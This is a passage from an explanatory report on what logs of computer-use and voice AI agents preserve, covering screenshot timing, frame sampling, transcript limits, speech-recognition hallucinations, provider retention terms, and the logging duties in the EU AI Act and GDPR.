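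The time of capture can be uncertain. In *cua-speedrun*, capturing a screenshot took about 0.26 to 0.35 seconds on average, and transferring it took another 0.21 to 0.24. If the harness records only when the file arrived, the picture may be around half a second older than its timestamp. This gap matters little for a static form but could matter a lot for a notification that appears for one second.

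When actions run in batches, the log goes longer without an image and has none, for example, between a click and the typing that follows it. A developer could log a screenshot after every action to help show where the typing went, but the harness would then have to mark the images that the model never received.

Fixes for stale screenshots also complicate the log. Chen and Wang's controller can use a new screenshot to correct the position of a pending click without calling the model again, so the final coordinates come from an image the model never saw. NightWatch can stop the model in the middle of a reply and restart the step with a new screenshot, which it did on 15% of steps in a test with changing web pages. A log of such a system needs to keep the abandoned attempt separate from the one that led to the click.

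### Frames the model never received

A logged video can also differ from what the model saw. Processing every frame takes a lot of compute, so a harness or provider may give the model only some of them. If the log contains the complete video, an investigator may see a warning light flash and conclude that the model ignored it, even though none of the selected frames showed the light.

The chance of missing a brief event depends on the sampling rate. If the software selects one frame every *T* seconds and an event lasting *d* seconds begins at a random moment, the chance that no selected frame shows it is 1 − *d*/*T* when *d* is shorter than *T*. A 0.2-second flash has an 80% chance of being missed at one frame per second and a 40% chance at three. At ten frames per second, at least one frame will show it.

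Software can check a screen more often than the model receives images. NightWatch works with ten frames per second, or about 65 over the average desktop gap of 6.51 seconds. Its small model can examine these frames for changes, but the large model that chooses the actions still receives only one screenshot per step. If the company kept all 65 frames, the log would need to show which frames each model received.

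Another system, AOI, samples the screen three times a second between steps and attaches only selected frames to the next screenshot, along with a written description. In Su and colleagues' tests, these additions increased the input for each call from about 4,500 to 7,000 tokens and raised the cost of the two agents by 52% and 37%, without improving their success on OSWorld. Su and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and had switched off AOI's list of page elements, so the comparison may not show AOI at its best. Still, the result helps explain why developers send so few frames.

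A video file and a sampling rate are not enough for an investigator to tell which frames the model saw. A filter may have removed a frame that the rate would have included, and a restarted step may have changed where the software started counting. The log has to include the position or time of each selected frame in the recording.

### What settles the question

To establish what the model received, the harness has to save three things for each model call: the exact bytes of every image it sent, the way it produced each image from the screen, and the list of images in the context. It has to do so when it sends the request, because later pruning can change the list. For call 6 in the 20-step run, with a full-HD screen and an older model, the record might look like this:

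| Part of the record | Contents at call 6 |
|---|---|
| Images in the context, in order | Screenshots 4, 5 and 6, with placeholders for 1 to 3 |
| Exact bytes sent | Three PNG files of 1456 × 819 pixels |
| Transformation | Full screen of 1920 × 1080, shrunk by the harness, not cropped |
| Changes by the provider | Padding to 1456 × 840, nothing cleared or summarized |

The exact bytes the harness sent show whether a digit was still legible after the image was resized and compressed. If the log has only the original, an investigator who knows the target size can make a similar copy. Anthropic found no difference between common resizing methods in its tests of click accuracy, so such a copy is probably good enough to judge legibility. Its bytes may still differ from those the harness sent, so its hash may not match that of the sent image.

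The investigator needs a record of the transformation as well as the bytes. Checking the coordinate conversion requires the original dimensions, and the investigator also needs to know whether the provider shrank the image again after receiving it. Anthropic has a per-image setting that lets developers rule this out by making the API reject an oversized image instead of resizing it. Even with this setting, Anthropic pads the image, converts its format and corrects its orientation where necessary.

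The list of images has to reflect the provider's changes as well as the harness's own. If the server cleared or summarized old messages, the harness should save the part of the response that reports this. For video, the list should name the individual frames.

This record shows what the model received, but not what was on the screen when the click arrived. In the expenses case, it would show the reminder over the amounts, but not whether the application had re-sorted the list since the capture. To show that, the harness needs to take a second screenshot immediately before the click and label it as one the model never received.

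## What is lost when a voice agent's record is only a transcript?

A voice agent's log may contain only the transcript that speech-recognition software produced, without the audio. How much an investigator can conclude from that transcript depends on the agent's design.

### Two designs for a voice agent

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, describes the two main designs. In a chain, which the paper calls a cascade, a recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio. Hybrids take in audio but use a synthesiser to speak the reply.

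In a chained voice agent, the language model receives the transcript rather than the audio, so logging the transcript preserves the model's exact input, just as logging the exact bytes of a screenshot would. But the transcript doesn't prove what the caller said, and the agent's operator may have no recording to check it against. tianpan.co's *Multimodal Traces*, a blog post on debugging such systems, describes a case in which the audio went to the recognition vendor and the operator never had a copy.

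A speech-to-speech model doesn't need a transcript. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference documentation for its speech interface, a separate recognition model transcribes the caller's words if the developer turns transcription on. The documentation describes the result as "a rough guide" that "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation". Transcription runs alongside the reply, so the text can arrive after the agent has answered.

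| | Chain | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model that decides | Transcript | Audio |
| Source of the transcript | The recogniser in the chain, before the decision | A separate recogniser, sometimes after the reply |
| What the transcript proves | What the model received, but not what the caller said | Neither |

In *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a thread on LiveKit's developer forum, Royi found that parts of a session's transcript were gibberish and asked how to log the text the model had used instead. The reply was that no such text exists, because the model works directly on the audio.

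In an insurance call described in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the speech model correctly interpreted the audio as "auto accident". OpenAI's workaround is to request a transcript separately from the same speech model. In its examples, this costs three to five times as much as ordinary transcription if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation.

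The second request reduces mismatches, but it is a new run of the model with different instructions, so its transcript may differ from how the model interpreted the audio during the call. For example, with the whole conversation available, the model might correctly transcribe a name that it misheard the first time.

Rerunning the original recogniser may not be possible for long either. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4o-transcribe, one of the recognisers in that guide, on 26 February 2027.

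### One transcript, two verdicts

In a hypothetical call, a hotel's voice agent asks a guest whether to cancel Friday's booking. The guest says "Don't cancel it" as a lorry passes, and the transcript reads "Cancel it." The agent keeps the booking. The guest then doesn't turn up, disputes the charge and cites the transcript as evidence.

If the agent is a speech-to-speech model, it may have heard the "Don't" that the separate recogniser missed, in which case it acted correctly and the transcript makes it look wrong. If the agent is a chain, its language model received "Cancel it" and ignored the instruction, which is a fault even though the outcome matches what the guest said. The hotel can't tell from the transcript whether the agent was at fault unless it knows the design, and it needs the recording to settle the dispute with the guest.

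A correct transcript can mislead too. Suppose the guest asks for a table for fifteen and a speech-to-speech agent hears "fifty", but the separate recogniser that produces the transcript writes "fifteen". The booking for fifty looks like a reasoning error, and a developer might rewrite the agent's instructions when the agent had actually misheard the number.

*τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of speech-to-speech agents, examined tasks that the agents could do in text but failed in clear speech. It classed 13 of 43 failures as logical errors, the largest group, and concluded that agents struggle with reasoning even when transcription is accurate. That may well be true, but an accurate transcript from a separate recogniser would not rule out mishearing by a speech-to-speech agent.

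### What even an accurate transcript leaves out

A transcript can have every word right and still omit the tone or pause that made the agent's reply sensible. "Fine, cancel it" can be consent or an angry remark, depending on the tone. An agent may have asked the same question twice because the user hesitated for a long time before saying "yes", but in the transcript the repetition looks like a malfunction. A transcript may also leave out filler words, false starts and repetitions, which OpenAI's sample transcription instructions explicitly tell the model to keep.

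The same instructions tell the model to return nothing for a turn that contains only silence or noise, and not to add its own labels for coughs or sighs. A smoke alarm in the caller's kitchen would therefore leave no entry, even if the agent reacted to it. Conversely, if someone on television says "yes" at the wrong moment, a transcript that doesn't separate speakers attributes the word to the caller.

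A transcript loses the order of overlapping speech. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I cancel Friday, or keep it?" and the caller says "yes" right after "Friday". The transcript shows the full question followed by the answer, which then seems to make no sense. For this reason, *Inquesto Score* (2026), a reliability test for voice agents, measures interruptions and late replies from the speech signals instead of inferring them from transcripts. Bogavelli and colleagues also use timestamps, for example to measure how long the two voices overlapped and how quickly the agent stopped when the caller cut in.

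Interruptions also affect the record of the agent's own words. OpenAI's server generates speech faster than it plays, so an interrupted reply usually has a part the caller never heard. The application can tell the server to cut off that part. The server then deletes its text transcript of the reply, to keep words the caller didn't hear out of the context. A harness that relied on the server's copy therefore loses the text of the whole reply. Saving the full text earlier avoids this, but the log then includes words the caller didn't hear.

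Software that detects speech can also make the record confusing. OpenAI's simpler detector relies on volume, and a developer can set the model to respond after a long silence. OpenAI warns that this "silence" may contain speech that the detector missed but the model picks up. An investigator would then see a stretch marked as silent, followed by an answer to something said during it.

Errors can also enter the agent's speech after the text is final. In a system that chains a language model to a speech synthesiser, the log typically holds the words the model wrote. If the synthesiser garbles a confirmation code, the log still shows the correct code.

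The sound is often available during a call, but OpenAI's routine event messages leave out the audio data, so a harness that logs every message can still end up with no sound. The harness can separately request the caller's audio, which it receives after noise reduction and speech detection. This processed audio is more useful than a raw microphone recording for judging what the model heard, because a word may be clearer or noisier in the raw version. The software company Splunk offers playable audio inside a trace for problems it describes as "invisible in a transcript alone", but not for traces that arrive through OpenTelemetry.

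### Sentences nobody said

Recognisers can also add text. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) cut nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the people interviewed had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

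Researchers ran Whisper twice on the same segments and checked by hand those where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." In the April run, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in the May run it added one about egg wash.

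Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions. The rate of inventions was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful, because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. Segments with inventions tended to have a larger share of non-speech, which suggests that pauses contribute to inventions.

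A small rate of invented text per segment adds up over a call. If each segment independently had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, a call of 50 segments would have about a 51% chance of containing some. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented text in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations.

These figures are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't show where the other services fail.

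Newer tests suggest the problem is wider. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several recognisers on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, though the same team built the test set.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that Whisper large-v3 still invented text for 86.88% of recordings without speech. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

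These percentages matter for the pauses, hold music and background noise in a telephone call, but they are not error rates for calls, which are mostly speech. How much of the non-speech audio reaches the recogniser depends on the speech detector in front of it.

The defect can also spread, because developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's output, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. One of these, Distil-Whisper, doesn't necessarily have the full problem, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that it hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

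*Calm-Whisper* also argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur within speech. That is plausible for "Thank you for watching!" in a call to a hotel, but not for "Cancel Saturday as well." *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiles a list of Whisper's most common inventions so that software can filter them out. Such a filter could also remove a phrase the caller really said, so an investigator would want the unfiltered transcript as well.

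In a chain, the language model receives a sentence the recogniser invented as if the caller had said it, and may act on it. With a speech-to-speech model, the invented sentence exists only in the log, and the agent appears to have ignored a request that nobody made. If the company has the recording, an investigator can use Koenecke and colleagues' method of running the audio through the recogniser several times, then listen first to the passages that change between runs.

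### The medical recordings that no longer exist

An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. It doesn't act on its own as an agent does, but it depends on speech recognition in the same way. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that a scribe from the company Nabla, built on Whisper, erased the original audio, so nobody could compare a transcript with the conversation. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

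Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said the company deletes the audio for "data safety reasons." William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) published a fuller answer two days after the report. It said that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve, and that clinicians had told it so. Clinicians could choose to store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. Nabla also said it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, and that its software checked each fact in a note against the transcript and other patient information.

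That last check can catch a note that departs from the transcript, but it could miss a sentence invented in the transcript itself. The clinician is a better safeguard, having been in the room and reviewing the note soon afterwards, but is more likely to notice an imaginary drug than a slightly wrong dose. Nabla's statement that users had never reported invention as a significant issue is weak evidence, because users had to notice the errors without a recording.

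*All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023, updated 2024) states that the software processes sound in small chunks and discards each one, so a complete recording never exists. By default, Nabla deletes transcripts and notes after 14 days and their backups a week later. Nabla's *Trust Center* still says that the company stores no audio by default.

Other services keep recordings for a limited time. Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, stores recordings from a scribe called Abridge for no more than 14 days, a spokesperson said in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Nextvisit AI's *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?* says that the company's ordinary recorder keeps audio for 30 days but that its live transcription saves none. A clinician who uses the live mode therefore cannot check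 the transcript against the audio later.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete both the recording and the transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, or to keep them longer if they need to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. But the guidance also suggests telling patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." An organisation that wants to keep recordings longer would have to tell patients something different before the consultation starts.

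### Does listening lead to a better diagnosis?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared investigators' diagnoses of the same failed calls from audio and from transcripts. The closest is *EVA-Bench*, in which Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems in 213 scenarios and used an audio model to check whether the agents had spoken codes, dates and amounts correctly. They state that transcript-only evaluation cannot detect such errors. The study identifies a type of failure that a transcript reader would miss, but it does not measure how often listening would change an investigator's conclusion.

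In their benchmark, the caller is a computer program with a written goal, so the researchers know what it was supposed to say. For chains, they can check whether the recogniser got each important name or code right. This check is useful because one wrong character makes a code useless but hardly affects the usual word error rate. A company investigating a real call has no script to compare with the transcript, so it needs the recording to make the same check.

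## How long are screenshots and recordings kept, and what does the law require?

Even if a company saves every screenshot and recording, the retention period may end before anyone notices a wrong payment and looks for the image behind it. Incident responders have had similar problems with other kinds of records. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue recalls clients who took three days to report that they couldn't find their logs, or had never stored them. She was describing cases in which employees used AI tools without approval, where firewall logs are usually the first records to disappear.

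The provider's terms govern how long its copy of a screenshot lasts, and the company's own settings govern any copy the harness saved.

### What providers state

OpenAI's most detailed rules on screenshots cover a service, since withdrawn, that worked in a virtual browser. According to its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted the chat. OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days.

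These terms helped investigators, because a chat from March would still contain its images a year later unless someone deleted it. But they gave control of the evidence to the user, whose unclear instruction might have caused the failure. A business customer could also set a retention policy for its whole workspace, which could delete the images sooner.

OpenAI now refers users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no retention period for that browser's screenshots. It says only that OpenAI handles information from websites according to the user's data-control settings.

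Under the general rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat remains until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat. Files can follow a different schedule, and in Enterprise workspaces some temporary files can expire after 48 hours.

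OpenAI doesn't make clear in its help pages on the cloud browser and on retention whether the browser's screenshots count as part of the chat or as temporary files. If they are part of the chat, they last as long as the old agent's did, but temporary files could disappear before anyone notices a mistake. A company that depends on these images would have to run a test task and check a few days later whether the screenshots are still there. A surviving image may also be useless. In an earlier version of the cloud-browser page, OpenAI warned that the final screenshot could occasionally appear blank even though the task had succeeded.

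Images that users attach themselves have different retention rules. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* explains that a screenshot attached to a regular chat may also be saved to the user's Library, where it can remain after the chat is gone. The user may therefore still have a copy of evidence that seemed lost.

Developers who use Anthropic's computer-use tool hold the original screenshots. Anthropic says in *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, which covers its commercial products, that it deletes all screenshots from its backend within 30 days by default, unless it has agreed on other terms with the customer. It keeps them that long to help enforce its usage policy, not to serve as the customer's archive.

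Some customers sign a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies after answering. Computer use is eligible for such an agreement, but Anthropic excludes "Covered Models", which have their own retention requirements. A company that switches its agent to a different model may therefore change how long Anthropic holds its screenshots, even if its logging settings stay the same. To find out whether the provider could still have a copy, an investigator has to check both the contract and which model was running that day.

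### What the compliance logs leave out

Large customers can also get a separate record for audits and legal searches. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's version, the Compliance Platform, included the conversations but not individual actions, such as the agent's use of its virtual computer or its requests to other apps. In the expenses case, a compliance officer would have seen the manager's instruction and the agent's closing message, but not the click at (812, 440), which even the company's two-line log contained.

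The platform also keeps its logs for only 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, so customers who want them for longer have to download them continuously and keep their download software up to date. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and removed the old one on 5 June. A company that hadn't moved its software by then would have had a gap in its archive from that day, possibly without knowing it.

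OpenAI records more for workspace agents, a separate product that lets organisations build shared agents around connected apps and files. It promises a trace of every run, and its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists log entries for the start, completion and failure of each run, the agent's messages, its calls to connected apps, and what it reads from and writes to memory. The list does not include screenshots, but that may matter little when the agent gets its information as text from a connected app, since the app probably still has the text.

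Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, was at the other extreme. OpenAI told business customers that the browser produced no compliance logs and that they shouldn't use it with regulated or confidential data. The warning is sensible, but it works only if every employee follows it.

### Gaps left on purpose

Some images are missing because the provider chose not to take them. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take control of the browser. OpenAI took no screenshots until the user handed control back, so the record did not include passwords.

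The gap also covers whatever else the user did in that time. Suppose the manager in the expenses case takes over to log in, sorts the list by amount, and returns control. The next screenshot shows the list in a new order, with no record of why. If the log marks when the user's control started and ended, an investigator can at least tell this gap apart from a lost file.

The newer cloud browser narrows the gap for logins. The user types the name and password into a secure form, which sends them to the remote browser without showing them to the model. Users can still take over the browser for other steps, but OpenAI does not repeat its earlier statement that capture stops while they do, so that may or may not be true of the new product.

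OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a research preview that regularly captured a Mac's screen so that the coding agent Codex would know what the user had been doing. Chronicle sent selected frames and the text in them to OpenAI's servers, where a model wrote summaries called memories. OpenAI didn't keep the images on its servers after this processing unless the law required it. While Chronicle was running, it deleted captures older than six hours from the Mac but kept the memories.

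A memory could therefore outlast its source by months. If the model misread 1,400 as 7,400 when writing a memory, the user had at most a few hours to find the image that would show the mistake.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, a rebuilt system according to 9to5Mac. It records events such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) state that it captures no screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input or system audio, and leaves out private browsing. A week after the launch, OpenAI extended it to Enterprise users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where Chronicle had never been available. OpenAI doesn't say whether dropping the images made this extension possible.

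Computer History is meant to give an agent context, so it would be unfair to judge it as an audit log, but it is an example of a company giving up pictures and keeping events. In the expenses case, a record like this would contain the click and the name of the application, but not the reminder that covered the amounts.

OpenAI treats meetings in much the same way. Its record mode turns speech into notes, and OpenAI deletes the audio immediately after transcription, according to its *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. The workspace's retention policy applies to the transcripts, which also appear in the compliance logs.

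### What a court can preserve

A court order to keep data overrides a company's deletion rules. In 2025 the New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI obtained an order that made it preserve chats it would normally have deleted. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI calls the demand an overreach that conflicts with its promises to users.

The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers who used the API without a zero-retention agreement. For these users, OpenAI had to keep even deleted chats, which it would otherwise have removed within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers.

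So did developers with zero retention, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and replies and so had nothing to preserve. A court order against deleting files cannot recover a screenshot that the company discarded as soon as the model had answered.

The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said that it still held some user data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. Users couldn't recover deleted chats from this store. Retained data can likewise be unavailable to someone investigating why an agent clicked the wrong button.

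Companies may also have to preserve evidence before any judge is involved. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, courts can act against a party that loses electronic records it should have kept in anticipation of a lawsuit, if the loss resulted from a failure to take reasonable steps and the records cannot be replaced. The harshest measures, such as telling a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone has complained will seldom meet that test, but continuing it after a serious complaint is much riskier.

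### The logging duty in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk. This class covers products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, the safety components of those products, and the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. An agent that reads job applications from a screen and rejects some of them would normally count as high-risk, while one that only approves expense claims probably would not.

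Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

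Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, can change that minimum.

The words "under their control" matter when an agent is built on another company's model. An employer that runs a recruitment agent on its own machines controls the harness's log but not Anthropic's copy of the screenshots, which is deleted after 30 days by default. If the employer relied on that copy, it would fall five months short of the required retention period. The employer, rather than the model company, may also be the recruitment system's provider, because under Article 25 an employer that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job can take on that role and its duties.

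None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities, which have a separate deadline.

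### Is a screenshot an "event"?

Article 12 does not specify whether an event includes the image that led to it, but the wording suggests that it usually doesn't. The general duty in Article 12 mentions only events, while Article 3 separately defines "input data" as data that a system is given or acquires itself and uses to produce its output. A screenshot given to an agent fits that definition well.

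The law mentions input data in a special rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as camera systems that search a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This suggests that "events" does not already include all input data, since the legislators would otherwise have had little reason to list it here.

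Even this rule covers only some of the frames an investigator might want. If the system wrongly matches a passer-by to a wanted person, the log must contain the frame, so an expert can examine it. The rule doesn't require keeping the frame if the system misses a wanted person, because there is no match. It therefore does more to protect people from false accusations than to help investigators study missed matches, which makes sense for a law about fundamental rights.

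One can reasonably argue that Article 12 requires some agents' input to be recorded. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and for an agent that decides from what it sees, a list of clicks may not provide that. Nian and colleagues' formal result supports this argument, because it shows that further entries cannot make up for a missing field that a rule depends on. If a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because a pop-up hid half of her CV, neither the provider nor the employer can discover this from a log entry that reads "application 212 rejected". The list for biometric systems is only a minimum for those systems, so it doesn't prove that other systems never need to record input.

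On balance, the text doesn't require every provider to save every screenshot, but it gives a regulator grounds to object if a provider saves none and can't explain how anyone would spot a dangerous error without them. A provider might also comply by, for example, logging a reference to each image and its hash, and keeping the image itself in a separate store for a shorter time. The duty hasn't started yet, so these readings are untested.

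A technical standard could narrow the range. The draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to set out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Its scope uses the same word as the EU AI Act, "events", and an information model can include a field for an image without requiring anyone to fill it. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

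### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers a screenshot if somebody in it is identifiable. The one in the expenses case names an employee and shows what that person spent. The reminder on top explains the error, but if it was for a hospital appointment, it may also reveal something about the manager's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

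Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR conflict most directly with full logging. Data minimisation allows a company to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Storage limitation allows it to keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle forbids screenshots. A company that wants to investigate wrong payments can argue that it needs the image because nobody can capture the same screen again. It would have more trouble defending an archive of every screen from every task, kept just in case.

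The GDPR doesn't set a retention period in days, so the company has to work one out. If employees have four months to dispute a reimbursement, it is easy to justify keeping the screenshots for those four months plus a few weeks to handle the dispute. Keeping them for three years would need a much better reason. For surveillance footage, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices treat a few days as normal and call for stronger justification beyond 72 hours. A robot that films a shop floor could face similar expectations, even though its frames are kept to explain its movements rather than for security.

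The meaning of "events" also affects what a company may keep under the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A legal obligation is one such basis, and the AI Act's duty, once it begins, will provide it for whatever the Act requires companies to keep. If an event includes the image, an employer can cite Article 26 as its reason for storing a picture of an applicant's CV. If it doesn't, the employer needs another basis, most likely its legitimate interest in finding errors, which it must weigh against the applicant's interests. The narrow reading therefore requires companies to keep less, but makes it harder for those that want to keep images to justify doing so.

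Written reasons help in either case. Wityak told Help Net Security that companies that document their decisions well, including decisions not to adopt a control, find it easier to defend themselves before a regulator. She has also seen the opposite, where a company noted that it needed a control and then did nothing. A short memo on why the company keeps screenshots for 150 days, and what happens when a complaint comes in, would help both the regulator and the next investigator.

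People in the pictures can ask for a copy of their data under Article 15, and the company normally has a month to answer. Under Article 17 they can ask for deletion, but the company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal obligation or a legal claim. Under Article 18, a person who needs the data for a legal claim can require the company to keep it, even if the company no longer needs it. That right is valuable to someone harmed by an agent's mistake, provided the image still exists when they learn of the mistake.

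### Consent to record speech

Many countries also have separate laws on making audio recordings of conversations. US federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party consents, and that party can be the business making the recording. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. In Germany, Section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to record another person's private speech without authority.

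A hotel whose voice agent takes calls from all three places will usually follow the strictest rule and announce the recording at the start. Some callers will object, and the hotel may then have only a transcript of their calls, which can't settle whether a guest said "Don't cancel it" or "Cancel it". Transcribing these calls may also be illegal, because some of these laws restrict listening in on a call as well as recording it, and the speech-recognition vendor may count as an outsider.

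Permission to record doesn't determine how long the hotel may keep the recording. Under the GDPR, the hotel also needs a legal basis for storing it. Consent is a weak basis for an audit log because the guest can withdraw it at any time, and the hotel must then delete the recording if it has no other basis. A guest in a dispute could therefore remove the evidence against their own account. The exception for legal claims might let the hotel keep the recording, but the hotel would have a stronger case if it had relied on its legitimate interests from the start and told the guest so.

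Anthropic tells developers of agents that control a screen to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling computer use in a product. That consent covers the person who starts the task but not, for example, a colleague whose expense claim is on the screen.

In a few fields, the law requires recordings. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, investment firms must record telephone conversations that relate to clients' orders and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. If a voice agent took such orders, the firm would need the audio and would have to warn clients beforehand. EU legislators decided that disputes over spoken orders justified the intrusion, but they have not set a general recording requirement for agents that book rooms or pay expenses.

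### An error in March, a complaint in July

An example with dates shows the effect of these rules. Suppose the expenses agent mistakenly approves the claim for 7,400 on 10 March 2026 and leaves the claim for 1,400 open. On 10 July, 122 days later, the employee complains that the 1,400 never arrived, and the company starts looking for the screenshot.

| Where a copy might be | What is left on 10 July |
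|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, chat still saved | The screenshots, except from periods of user control |
| ChatGPT agent, chat deleted on 31 March | Nothing, since OpenAI's 90 days ended on 29 June |
| OpenAI's compliance logs, never downloaded | Nothing, since the 30 days ended on 9 April |
| Anthropic's backend, default terms | Nothing, since the 30 days ended on 9 April |
| Provider with a zero-retention agreement | Nothing, and there was no stored copy in March either |
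| The company's own store, 90-day limit | Nothing, since the limit passed on 8 June |
| The company's own store, 150-day limit | Every image the harness saved, until 7 August |

In most rows, the image was gone weeks before anyone had a question about it, and this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The company could show that a 90-day limit respected the GDPR, and the AI Act imposed no logging duty in March 2026. If the manager had deleted the chat on 20 April instead of 31 March, OpenAI might still have had the screenshots on 10 July, but the manager could not have opened them.

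With the 150-day limit, the company has four weeks to act. It should copy the images from that run to storage that isn't automatically deleted, and it can rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims if the dispute looks likely to go further. The employee can also ask for a copy or require the company to keep the image. If the company lets the deletion run on 7 August and the case later reaches a US court, it will have difficulty explaining the loss.

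The AI Act would change the outcome only for a different agent and in a later year. Suppose a recruitment agent that came onto the market in January 2028 wrongly rejects an applicant on 10 March 2028, and she complains on 10 July. The employer must keep the logs under its control until at least 10 September, so they should still exist when she complains. Under the narrow reading of Article 12, they may contain only a time, an application number and the word "rejected". She could then prove that the agent had rejected her, but might have no way to find out whether it had seen her whole CV.

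## Can the agent's own words stand in for a missing image?

Many agents write text at each step, such as a description of the screen, a reason for the next action or a summary of progress. This text often outlasts the screenshots, as it did in *SEAM*, so an investigator may still have a sentence about a missing image.

### Why keep the words

A description takes up much less space than a screenshot. If an agent writes 300 characters at each of 50 steps, the text comes to about 15 kilobytes, compared with 30 megabytes for the 50 screenshots in the earlier example. Anyone with access can also search the text, for example to find every run in which the agent mentioned a pop-up. Text tends to reveal less, too. "I will approve the claim for 1,400" contains no colleague's name or calendar reminder, although an agent can copy a name or a diagnosis into its notes.

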